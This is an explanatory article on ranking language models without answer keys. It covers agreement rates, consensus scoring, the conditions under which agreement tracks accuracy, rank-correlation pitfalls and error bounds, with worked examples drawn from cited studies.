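# Ranking language models without answer keys from agreement on their outputs

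## What does ranking models without an answer key involve?

Ranking language models without an answer key means ordering them by accuracy on a set of questions when nobody has the correct answers. Graders normally measure accuracy by comparing each model's answers with the key. Without one, they must rank the models using only a table of their answers, with one row per question and one column per model. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) posed the problem this way in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, with no prior assumption about which models were good.

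The methods rely on the fact that most questions have one correct answer and many wrong ones. Two models that both answer correctly will agree, while two models that are guessing usually will not. A model that often agrees with the rest of the pool (the set of models under comparison) is therefore more likely to be accurate than one that seldom does. How far this holds depends on the kinds of errors the models make. It can fail for the leader (the most accurate model in the pool), because the leader may agree with no other model on the questions that only it answers correctly.

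### Where the situation arises

Often nobody has written out the right outputs because the task is new, as when a company wants a model to triage support tickets for its own product or a clinic wants one to summarize notes. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, designed a ranking system for this case. They argue that a public benchmark (a standard test set) on a related subject may be no substitute, since its questions may have leaked into the models' training data. To demonstrate this problem, they trained a very small model to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on those, while GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini scored higher, with 81% to the small model's 74%.

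Sometimes an answer key exists but its owner cannot release it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) describes this as common in finance, where confidentiality and compliance rules prevent release. In other cases the only obstacle is the cost of labeling, which can be reduced by labeling just some of the questions. Select-LLM, a method from *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025), asks an annotator to answer only the questions on which the top candidates for best model disagree most. It found the best model with up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest competing method, so a few labels are probably worth buying when the budget allows.

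A harder case comes when the questions exceed what the available graders can answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this the post-comprehension regime. They list four conditions, any one of which is enough to bring it about:

- people can no longer reliably write questions that test the best models;
- they cannot verify a proposed reference answer;
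- they cannot evaluate a whole solution;
- they cannot tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, encountered the second and third of these when they collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Models' answers to 144 of the questions passed an automated screen. Human reviewers managed to check the answers to 91 of those and accepted 10.

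The two cases differ in how well anyone can check the ranking method. For a new but ordinary task, someone can label a sample later and see whether the ranking was right. For questions too hard for the graders, the only evidence comes from easier questions that have a key, and one has to hope that the method works as well on the harder ones.

### Ranking, estimating accuracy and finding the answers

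Ranking models is easily confused with two related tasks, estimating each model's accuracy and working out the correct answers. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) separated ranking from working out the answers for automatic classifiers. They asked whether one could rank classifiers of unknown reliability, and whether one could combine them into a better classifier.

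Knowing all the correct answers would be enough to calculate each model's accuracy, and knowing the exact accuracies would be enough to rank the models. Neither step can be reversed. For example, a ranking doesn't determine the accuracies, since models at 90%, 80% and 70% have the same order as models at 40%, 30% and 20%. Ranking therefore requires the least information of the three tasks.

Grading models against estimated answers can misrank models with similar accuracy, even when most of the estimates are correct. Suppose a method recovers the correct answer to 95% of the questions, and two models differ in accuracy by two percentage points. If the method's wrong answers to the remaining 5% match the weaker model's mistakes, grading against the recovered answers will rank the weaker model first.

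Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use agreement between models to find correct answers rather than to rank the models. They estimate each model's reliability, meaning its probability of being correct, from agreement alone and weight its votes accordingly. Nine small models combined this way answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model in the pool. They caution that these reliabilities hold within their statistical model and need not equal the true accuracies. The discrepancy matters little for voting as long as the combined answers are correct, but it is harmless for ranking only if it doesn't change the models' order.

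### Comparing answers and grading them

A ranking procedure can use a model as a source of answers, which a program compares with other models' answers, or as a grader that reads and judges another model's answers. Dhurandhar and colleagues allow both in their triplet method, in which each of three models judges the other two. A "judge" in this method may be a model prompted for its opinion or a set of answers against which a program measures the other models' answers.

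Grading is attractive because a model may recognize a good answer that it could not have produced. However, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn that graders differ substantially in reliability, so counting them equally can bias a leaderboard, and more data can then make the wrong result look more certain. Nie and colleagues tested model graders on difficult exam questions for which they had the answer key. The graders overrated their own answers and those of models from the same developer. When six graders of varying strength ranked five models, four of the five were ranked first by at least one grader, and only the strongest grader reproduced the true order. Even with the best combination of graders they tried, only 40% of the approved answers were correct.

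Comparing answers avoids this kind of favoritism because no model rates another, but it is still vulnerable to mistakes that several models share.

### The basic quantities in a small example

The table below shows three invented models answering five multiple-choice questions. The last column is the key, which a ranking method would not see.

| Question | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Correct (hidden) |
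|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | A | D |
| 3 | A | C | C | A |
| 4 | C | C | D | C |
| 5 | A | D | B | B |

X is right four times, Y three times and Z twice, so their accuracies are 80%, 60% and 40%, and X is the leader.

The agreement rate of two models is the share of questions on which they give the same answer. X and Y match on questions 1, 2 and 4, a rate of 60%. Y and Z match on questions 1 and 3, a rate of 40%, and X and Z match only on question 1, a rate of 20%. Free-text answers rarely match exactly, so for them the agreement rate becomes an average similarity between outputs. A model's average agreement is the mean of its agreement rates with each of the others, which is 40% for X, 50% for Y and 30% for Z. Durmazkeser and colleagues use nearly the same quantity as a noisy stand-in for a model's true score when tuning their method.

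The consensus answer to a question is the one that models in the pool give most often, and it is used in place of the correct answer. Here the consensus answers to the first four questions are B, D, C and C. Question 5 has none because all three models answer differently. X matches three of the four consensus answers, Y matches all four and Z matches two.

Both calculations correctly put Z last, and both put Y ahead of X. Y comes out ahead because of question 3, where Y and Z make a shared error, meaning that two or more models give the same wrong answer. This raises the agreement of Y and Z and makes their wrong answer the consensus, which counts against X even though X is right. If Z had answered D instead, X and Y would have tied at an average agreement of 40%.

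Real models miss the same questions far more often than they would by chance. Zhang and colleagues gave two advanced models from different companies, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 4,264 finance test items. Both models missed 282 items, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. On 159 of these, each model also largely kept to its wrong answer when the researchers reworded or otherwise varied the question. The two models may have given different wrong answers to the same item, so these figures are an upper limit on how often they made the same error.

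### Checking a recovered ranking

Researchers test a ranking method on questions that have an answer key. They withhold the key from the method, then compare its ranking of the models with the one based on the key. They usually measure the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for an exact reversal.

Spearman's rank correlation is based on the difference d between each model's true and recovered rank. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Kendall's is the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The two can give different scores for the same ranking. The best ranking of thirteen models that Apartsin and Aperstein recovered scores 0.95 by Spearman and 0.87 by Kendall.

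Neither number shows where in the list the mistakes fall. Suppose a ranking of ten models puts the best one fifth and shifts the four below it up by one. One model has moved four places and four have moved one, so Σd² is 16 + 4 = 20, and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/990, or 0.88. The ranking has the wrong winner, even though most readers would call 0.88 a good result. A ranking that instead puts the worst model sixth and shifts the four above it down by one also scores 0.88, but has the right winner.

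Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe rank-biased overlap as a top-weighted measure of similarity between rankings. At each depth d, it takes the share of models that the two top-d lists have in common, and it averages these shares with weights (1 − p)p^(d−1). A smaller p puts more weight on the first places. Mean average precision at k uses only the top k. To compute it, one goes down the recovered top k and, at each model that is also in the true top k, records the share of models so far that are in the true top k. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by k, and the mean is taken over repeated trials.

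Calculated with the usual formulas, the ten-model example and a randomly shuffled list compare as follows.

| Measure | Best model moved to fifth | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.88 | 0 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.82 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average precision at 5 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Average precision at 3 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| First place correct | no | one time in ten |

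Average precision at 5 is perfect here because the recovered top five contains the right five models and their order does not count. Rank-biased overlap is only slightly more sensitive to order at p = 0.95, because first place gets only 5% of the weight. At p = 0.5, the same example scores 0.32.

Rank-biased overlap also gives a high value to a random order. Two complete lists of the same ten models must agree fully at depth ten, and the standard way of extending the measure beyond the end of the lists assumes the same agreement at all further depths. Those depths hold about 60% of the weight at p = 0.95, the value Dhurandhar and colleagues use. In one of their tests, on ten models, a language model trained as a grader scored 0.81 on rank-biased overlap, 0.20 on mean average precision at 3 and 0.35 at 5. If they computed the measures in the usual way, shuffling the models would achieve the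 same scores.

Someone who plans to use only the top-ranked model would naturally check whether it is the best one and, if not, how much accuracy is lost by choosing it. Simple regret measures this loss as the accuracy of the best model minus the accuracy of the chosen one. Missing the best model may hardly matter if it leads the runner-up by one point, but it does matter if the lead is ten points. A rank correlation does not distinguish between these two mistakes.

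Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, measured how often the two kinds of check conflict. They tested six methods for choosing among 43 models that match images with text, over 22 tasks. For each task, they compared the methods in pairs, leaving out ties. In 43.1% of these comparisons, the method with the higher Kendall correlation on the top five had chosen the less accurate model. These methods do not use agreement between answers, so the rate may differ for methods that do, but the weakness is in the correlation measure and would affect them too.

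Adding questions may improve one check more than the other. *NEX* (2026), which presents a way to rank models using their internal activity, reports that the correlation with true accuracy leveled off quickly as the number of problems grew, while the regret of the top choice kept falling. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the choice of winner most directly, by drawing 1,000 random samples of questions from each dataset and counting how often their method picked the model that was truly best on the sample.

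## When does agreement with other models track accuracy?

Agreement tracks accuracy to the extent that correct answers coincide and wrong ones differ. In *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are alike and unhappy ones differ. They studied crowdsourcing, in which many workers label the same items, and proved that under certain conditions a worker's expected average distance from the others increases linearly with the worker's error rate.

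Anthropologists relied on the same idea much earlier. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) estimates how much each informant knows about a subject when the researcher does not know the answers. It cites fieldwork by Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster asked again, which suggested that agreement reflected knowledge. Romney and colleagues then worked out how often two informants' answers should match, given how much each knows, and their result carries over directly to models.

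### The agreement formula

Suppose that every question has K answer options, one of them correct, and that models i and j answer each question correctly with probabilities a_i and a_j. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether i is correct on a question gives no information about j. Finally, suppose that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong options.

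The two models can then match in two ways. Both are correct with probability a_i a_j. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j), and in that case they pick the same wrong option one time in K − 1. Adding the two gives

P(agree) = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)/(K − 1).

If model i improves, it matches j more often on correct answers and less often on wrong ones. Each unit of improvement raises agreement by a_j and lowers it by (1 − a_j)/(K − 1), for a net change of (K a_j − 1)/(K − 1). This is positive exactly when a_j exceeds 1/K, the accuracy of blind guessing.

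*Vector Prism* (2025), a paper on animating graphics that has to combine several unreliable labels, puts the same formula in a form that makes the condition easier to see:

P(agree) = 1/K + K/(K − 1) · (a_i − 1/K)(a_j − 1/K).

Two models that guess at random among K answers agree at a rate of 1/K. Two models agree more often than that if both are more accurate than guessing, or if both are less accurate.

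The table gives the results for four answer options. In the first row, for example, the 90% model and the 60% model are both correct on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.4/3 = 1.3%.

| Accuracy of the other model | Agreement of a 90% model with it | Agreement of a 60% model with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.3% | 41.3% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 22.7% |

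The order reverses when the models are compared with one that is 20% accurate. Most of that model's answers are wrong, and the 60% accurate model matches more of them because it is wrong more often than the more accurate model.

A ranking uses average agreement, so it compares each model with the whole pool. When two models i and j are compared within a pool of N, their agreement with each other counts equally for both and cancels out. Only their agreement with the other N − 2 models separates them. If ā is the mean accuracy of those others, the expected difference in average agreement is

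(a_i − a_j) · (N − 2)/(N − 1) · (Kā − 1)/(K − 1).

The more accurate of the two models therefore has the higher expected agreement exactly when ā exceeds 1/K. Some models in the pool can be worse than guessing, as long as the others keep ā above 1/K.

Even when the condition is met, the ranking may be unclear. In a large pool with four options and ā at 60%, a model that leads by ten points in accuracy leads by about 4.7 points in average agreement. With ā at 30%, the same lead in accuracy gives a lead of only 0.7 points in agreement. If the pool is small or the questions are few, chance can easily outweigh a difference of that size.

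### A distant leader

The condition does not limit how far ahead the leader can be. For example, suppose ten models answer four-option questions, nine with an accuracy of 40% and one with 95%. The leader agrees with each of the others on 39.0% of questions. The others agree with one another on 28.0%, so each has an average agreement of 29.2% once the leader is included. The leader therefore ranks first in average agreement by almost ten points.

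The correct answer earns the most agreement even though most of the pool is wrong on most questions, because the wrong models disagree among themselves. On a typical question, 40% of the other models choose the correct option and only 20% choose each wrong option. Under these assumptions, a model does not rank lower for being far more accurate than the rest. If a leader does rank too low on a large set of questions, at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

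### Tests on human decision makers

The most thorough test of the idea concerns people making yes/no decisions. With two options there is only one way to be wrong, so two people who both err always agree, and the threshold 1/K becomes one half. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues derived this case separately in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019). They first compared everyone with a single benchmark person and found that more accurate people agree more with the benchmark if the benchmark is right more than half the time. Because we may not know whether a given person is that accurate, they then averaged each person's agreement with everyone else. Their condition for this version is that mean accuracy must exceed 0.5 and remain above it when any two people are left out.

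They used simulations to see what happens when decisions are not independent. They drew groups of ten people from populations with many distributions of accuracy and gave each group 10, 25 or 100 cases, repeating every setting 2,500 times. To create dependence, they chose one member at random and rearranged the others' right and wrong decisions to line up with that person's, without changing anyone's accuracy. They did this to three degrees, from not at all to as far as possible.

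When mean accuracy exceeded 0.5, average agreement and accuracy were positively correlated in every setting except when there were very few cases and dependence was strongest. The correlation grew stronger with more cases and weaker with greater dependence.

These results are reassuring only when the dependence is fairly benign. Kurvers and colleagues assumed that dependence did not differ systematically between groups of people or kinds of cases, and they give an example in which such differences eliminate the relationship between agreement and accuracy even though mean accuracy is above 0.5. Even when the two are positively correlated across a whole group, the person ranked first by agreement may not be the most accurate.

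They then examined four existing datasets in which the truth eventually became known. Later medical findings provided it for the cancer cases, and the actual outcomes provided it for the forecasts.

| Task | Decision makers | Cases | Rank correlation (Spearman) between average agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer diagnosis | 40 dermatologists | 108 images of lesions | 0.83 |
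| Geopolitical forecasting | 90 forecasters | 94 events | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger | 99 participants | 1,000 pairs | 0.84 |

The data suited the method because mean accuracy was well above chance in all four tasks, people differed a lot in skill, and their decisions were only moderately correlated. Accurate people made similar decisions, while inaccurate people did not agree especially closely with anyone, much as the Anna Karenina principle predicts.

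The lower figure for breast cancer may partly reflect a mismatch between the two measures. Kurvers and colleagues scored the doctors by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without cancer, but they calculated agreement over all cases. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so being good at spotting cancers does little to raise a radiologist's agreement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure for skin cancer was still 0.83 despite a similar imbalance in the data.

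They tested whether agreement can identify good performers in advance by measuring it on up to 60 randomly chosen training cases and selecting the half, quarter or twentieth of people who agreed most with the others. They then scored the selected people on different cases and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. In every dataset, the selected people did substantially better than average. Their advantage grew with stricter cutoffs and more training cases, and 20 to 30 cases were enough for reliable selection. The method also identified poor performers and worked in pools of only three people.

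The strictest cutoff selected about five radiologists or two dermatologists, so the experiment shows that the people with the highest agreement are good, but not that agreement can identify the single best one.

Kurvers and colleagues also divided the cases by whether the majority was right. High agreement went with high accuracy when the majority was right, but the relationship disappeared when it was wrong. They write that the method "does not succeed in selecting individuals that solve these more difficult cases". It relies on the questions that most people get right to find people who are good overall.

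Romney and colleagues had earlier seen both the success and the weakness on a smaller scale. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and estimated each student's knowledge using only the matches between students' answers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores, corrected for guessing. When they used the estimates to reconstruct the answer key, they got 39 of the 40 answers right. They missed a false statement that Burton was the surname of the star of *Spartacus*, which most of the students believed.

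The method suits forecasting because the events may be years away. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that similarity to other forecasters could identify talented ones before any event had been decided. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, with 894 participants, reports that scores based on other people's forecasts measured skill more efficiently than scores based on the outcomes. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so an excellent forecast of a 70% chance looks bad three times in ten, and the crowd's average can be a more stable standard. This advantage does not apply to exam questions, because their correct answers don't depend on luck.

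### Is the pool competent enough?

Of the three assumptions, a competent pool is the easiest to accept for language models. On four-option questions, the models other than the two being compared only need an average accuracy above 25%, and current models exceed that on most tests. When answers are short free text, K is effectively very large, so the threshold is close to zero if errors are evenly spread.

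*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes a case where agreement tracked accuracy almost perfectly. The researchers ran four models, each in two modes, on charts of the kind used in eye tests. How often each of the eight combinations matched the most common answer had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy. This was an easy test for the method, since accuracies ranged from about 43% to 97% and the most common reading was correct on most charts. The researchers warn that on one chart, where every symbol faced right, the models' shared tendency to answer "right" would make agreement and accuracy match for the wrong reason.

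Agreement rates alone cannot always confirm that a pool of models is competent. Under the formula, four-option models that are all 40% accurate agree on 28% of questions, and so do models that are all 10% accurate. Ranking by agreement would give the correct order in the first pool and the reverse order in the second. Agreement above one third would confirm competence if wrong answers spread evenly across the options, because two models that are always wrong would then match only a third of the time. Anyone who doubts that assumption needs outside evidence, such as results on similar questions that have an answer key.

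### Do wrong answers spread evenly?

On multiple-choice tests, models choose some wrong options more often than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%.

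Meir and colleagues worked out how this affects the ranking. Let θ be the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide, and suppose that models still err independently and that their wrong answers are distributed over the options in the same proportions. The agreement formula becomes a_i a_j + θ(1 − a_i)(1 − a_j), and the ranking is correct when the mean accuracy of the other models exceeds θ/(1 + θ). If wrong answers are spread evenly, θ is 1/(K − 1) and the threshold is 1/K, as before. If all wrong answers coincide, θ is 1 and the threshold is one half, the same as for yes/no questions.

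Putting the measured rates into this expression gives thresholds of about 38% for θ = 0.60 and 47% for θ = 0.87. These figures are rough because real models do not all share the same θ, but they suggest that tempting wrong options have a limited effect on their own. Such options raise the accuracy that the pool needs, but never above 50%, so a pool that averages 70% would still rank its members correctly if their errors were independent.

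Agreement is a less reliable sign of competence when a wrong answer is tempting enough to attract many models. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than half of the wrong responses, any answer given in more than half of all responses must be correct. If a single wrong answer can account for all the wrong responses, even a unanimous answer can be wrong. Which case applies depends on which answer is correct, so nobody can determine it from unlabeled responses.

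### Are errors independent?

Independence is the least plausible of the three assumptions. Language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, and some questions are harder than others for all of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three datasets. The models matched the labels on 66%, 81% and 91% of items on average, but all 32 disagreed with the label on 38, 8 and 4 items, respectively. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item in each dataset. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten models used as graders provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

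Researchers still use the independence assumption. Rozza and colleagues adopt it to estimate reliabilities, along with the assumption that errors are evenly spread, because fully modeling which wrong answers each model favors would require far more parameters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use the agreement formula to calculate how often two models of given accuracy would match if they were independent, and treat any agreement above that baseline as a sign that the models make similar mistakes. They find that this excess grows as models become more capable, so a pool of more capable models meets the competence condition more easily but fits the independence assumption less well.

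How much the failure matters depends on why the models miss the same questions. Suppose first that the questions differ only in difficulty, and that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On the hardest four-option questions, each option, right or wrong, then gets 25% of the other models' answers, so a model that knows the correct answer agrees with them as often as one that guesses. So if one model is at least as likely as another to be right on every question, its expected agreement is at least as high. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* notes that differences in difficulty could explain some of the clustering it found.

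Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy on misleading questions, where models do worse than guessing. If only 10% of the other models are right and the rest are spread evenly over three wrong options, a correct answer matches 10% of them and a wrong answer matches 30%. If the rest all choose the same wrong option, that answer matches 90%. A pool with a mean accuracy of 70% passes every threshold given above but may still do worse than guessing on many questions. If the most accurate model's advantage lies mainly on those questions, its correct answers there will reduce its agreement with the others.

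## How are models scored against the most common answer?

Consensus scoring is the simplest way to turn agreement into a ranking. A program builds a substitute answer key from the models' own answers, then grades every model against it. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tried this on ten systems that judged whether documents were relevant to a search, and called the substitute key "pseudo-gold". Dhurandhar and colleagues later used consensus scoring as a baseline for their triplet method.

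### Building the key

The procedure has four steps.

1. Every model answers every question without seeing the other models' answers.
2. A program converts the answers to a common form, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same answer.
3. The most frequent answer to each question becomes its consensus answer. All votes count equally, unlike in the weighted vote of Rozza and colleagues.
4. Each model's score is the share of questions on which it gave the consensus answer.

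The second step has to count two correct answers as agreeing even when their formats differ. For multiple-choice questions, comparing the chosen letters is enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used software to check whether two mathematical expressions were equal, and treated two programs as the same answer if they produced identical outputs on a shared set of inputs.

Some outputs contain no usable answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on 1,500 questions about images, and one model gave no readable choice on 154 of them. Those 154 questions were not a random sample. Leaving them out would inflate the model's score if they were mostly hard, while counting them as wrong would lower its score for a formatting problem.

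### Ties and weak majorities

A consensus answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half of all votes. Jung and Lease broke ties at random. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) uses the tied label that comes first alphabetically. This is easy to reproduce but favors labels early in the alphabet. In the paper's task with the labels "background", "method" and "result", "background" wins every tie it is in. The choice hardly mattered with eleven models, since at most 1.44% of the items in any of the paper's tests were tied.

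*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) combines eight answers from a single model and scores a tie by the average result of a random draw, which avoids having to choose between the tied answers. In consensus scoring, the same rule would give half a point to a model that chose one of two tied answers.

Narrow majorities are a bigger problem than ties, because the consensus is less likely to be right when the vote is split. Liu had four models solve 500 competition math problems. All four agreed on 85% of the problems, and their answer was correct 99.5% of the time. At least three agreed on 94%, and their answer was correct 98.5% of the time. Keeping only the questions with a clear majority should therefore make the consensus answers more accurate.

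However, a question that all the models answer the same way doesn't help rank them, because they all get the same mark. A strict filter makes the key more accurate but removes the questions that separate the models. The ranking has to come from questions on which the models disagree, which is where the key is least reliable.

If the models being graded don't vote, they can still differ on items where all the voters agree. *DelegationBench* (2026) had three people label 156 scenarios according to whether an AI agent should act or ask first, dropped the 7 without a majority, and ranked ten models on the other 149. A ranking based on only the 79 unanimous scenarios had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking.

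### When a model votes on its own key

Each model's own answer counts toward the most common answer it is scored against, which inflates its score. Suppose three models guess blindly on four-option questions, with ties broken at random. All three agree on 1/16 of the questions, so all three match the consensus there. Exactly two agree on 9/16, and a given model is in that pair two-thirds of the time. All three differ on 6/16, and the tie-break picks a given model's answer a third of the time. Each model therefore scores 1/16 + 6/16 + 2/16, or 56%, although its accuracy is 25%.

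The remedy is to score each model against the most common answer among the other models. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes this procedure for radiologists who rate how likely a lung nodule is to be malignant. It compares each radiologist with the median rating of the others, counts a median above 3 as malignant and one below 3 as benign, and excludes cases at exactly 3. Under a leave-one-out rule, the three guessing models would each score 25%, their true accuracy.

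Counting a model's own vote toward the consensus inflates its score, but this affects the scores more than the ranking. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, their votes cancel, so the other models' votes determine which of the two matches the consensus. The inflation matters if someone reads the scores as estimates of accuracy, compares scores from pools of different sizes, or grades a new model on an answer key that the older models voted on.

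With three models, leave-one-out scoring with half points for ties equals average agreement. Models X, Y and Z from the earlier example score 40%, 50% and 30% either way. In larger pools the two measures differ, because a consensus answer counts the same whether it leads by one vote or ten, while average agreement takes every vote into account. Jung and Lease compared both, computing average agreement by using each system's answers in turn as the key for the others. On their validation data, majority vote was the worst of the ten methods they tried at ranking the systems by accuracy, and average agreement was among the best.

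### From apparent error to true error

The share of questions on which a model disagrees with the consensus is its apparent error. An exact formula connects it to the true error. It uses four quantities:

- b is the model's true error rate;
- d is the error rate of the consensus;
- W is the share of questions on which both are wrong;
- S is the share on which both give the same wrong answer.

The model can disagree with the consensus in three ways. It may be wrong where the consensus is right, which happens on b − W of the questions. It may be right where the consensus is wrong, on d − W. Or both may be wrong with different answers, on W − S. Adding these gives

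apparent error = b + d − W − S.

The formula does not assume that models err independently or that the pool is competent. Its effect on the ranking is clearer when it is written as d + (b − W) − S. When all models are scored against the same key, d is the same for each. A model therefore loses a point for each error it makes where the consensus is right, and gains one for each error it shares with the consensus.

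In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) derives the formula for two answer options, where W and S are equal. He observes that disagreement with the consensus counts a model's private errors in full but subtracts its shared ones, so "conforming to a biased majority is rewarded".

The formula also implies that the apparent error is always within d of the true error, b. The apparent error minus b equals d − W − S, and S cannot exceed W, which cannot exceed d. This difference is highest, at +d, when the model is right on every question that the consensus gets wrong, and lowest, at −d, when the model repeats every consensus error.

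At worst, two models' scores are off by d in opposite directions, so models whose accuracies differ by more than 2d are always ranked in the correct order. Nikolaou proves the same bound for any number of answer options. The top-ranked model is therefore at most 2d less accurate than the best one.

If the consensus is wrong on 5% of questions, scoring against it can reverse the order of two models only if their accuracies differ by less than ten points. Suppose model A is 90% accurate and model B is 81% accurate. If A is right wherever the consensus is wrong, its apparent error is 10 + 5 = 15%. If B repeats all the consensus's errors, its apparent error is 19 − 5 = 14%, so B ranks first. If B were 79% accurate, its apparent error would be 16% and it would rank second.

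Leave-one-out scoring gives each model a slightly different key, so the safe gap between two models becomes the sum of their keys' error rates. When every model in the pool gives the same wrong answer, they all gain a point and their order does not change. If this happens on a share u of the questions, the safe gap shrinks to 2(d − u).

### How often is the consensus wrong?

Using the bound requires the value of d, which cannot be determined from unlabeled answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that d cannot be determined this way for models whose information about the correct answer all comes from the same internal summary of the question.

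Nikolaou shows that d is at most twice the average error of the pool, because the consensus can only be wrong on questions that at least half of the models get wrong. This bound is weak. If the pool's average accuracy is 90%, the consensus could still be wrong on 20% of questions, and only a gap of more than 40 points between two models' scores would guarantee that they are ranked correctly.

Similar questions with an answer key give a better estimate. Liu measured the consensus of four models from different developers on seven such tests. The last column below applies the bound to those results.

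| Test | Consensus wrong (d) | Safe gap in accuracy (2d) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 2.7% | 5.4 points |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 4.4% | 8.8 points |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 26.6% | 53.2 points |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 30.0% | 60.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 54.2% | none |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 56.7% | none |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | none |

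The bound is useful only on the two easiest tests. On GSM8K, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 1.4% of the questions, which reduces the safe gap to 2.6 points. On the harder tests the ranking may still be right, but the bound cannot guarantee it.

How far the scores are off depends largely on how often models repeat the consensus's errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both miss a question, they often choose the same wrong option. The models in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* did so 64–74% of the time. Highly accurate models can also share errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different providers as graders. Each was 91–93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

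Some apparent consensus errors may be errors in the official key. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, all the readable answers to 134 of the 1,500 questions (8.9%) agreed with one another and contradicted the key. A separate study found labeling errors in the benchmark at a rate of the same order.

### A wide spread of accuracies

The correlation of 0.998 in the eye-chart study, *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, came from eight combinations of model and mode whose accuracies differed by up to 54 points. The most accurate combination scored 97.2% against the consensus and 97.0% against the true key, and the least accurate scored 44.2% and 43.0%.

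With such a spread, a correlation between scores can be high even when the order at the top is wrong. The three best combinations had accuracies of 97.0%, 96.6% and 93.3%. If the consensus scores had equaled the accuracies except that first and third place were swapped, the correlation would still have been 0.995. Each combination's answers also counted toward the key used to score it, which the researchers say makes their figure a slight overestimate.

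Shared errors were limited and did not create a strong false consensus because the models favored different wrong answers. When they were wrong, Grok and Gemini tended to answer "right", Claude "down", and GPT in its slower mode "up". Claude and Gemini both did badly on the chart where every symbol faced up, but Claude mostly read it as "down", while most of Gemini's errors across the charts were "right".

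### Agreement with a single partner

*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) measures agreement with one small "student" model instead of a consensus. The student labels each text by comparing it with labeled examples, which make up 5% of the data. The language model then labels the text twice, once without the student's label and once with it. A text counts as consistent if all three labels match, and the language model's score is the ratio of consistent to inconsistent texts.

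The experiment covered four language models and ten datasets. The model with the highest ratio was also the most accurate on six datasets, a reported success rate of 60%. On the other four, it was 0.2, 1.2, 4.4 and 7.8 points less accurate than the best model. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ratio on all ten datasets. Always choosing Gemini without looking at the data would have worked equally well, so the result is poor evidence that the ratio identifies the best model for a particular task.

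Chen and colleagues also found correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 between the ratio and accuracy, but they calculated these across datasets for one model at a time. The correlations show that a model's ratio is higher on tasks it does well, but they don't establish that the ratio can rank models on the same task.

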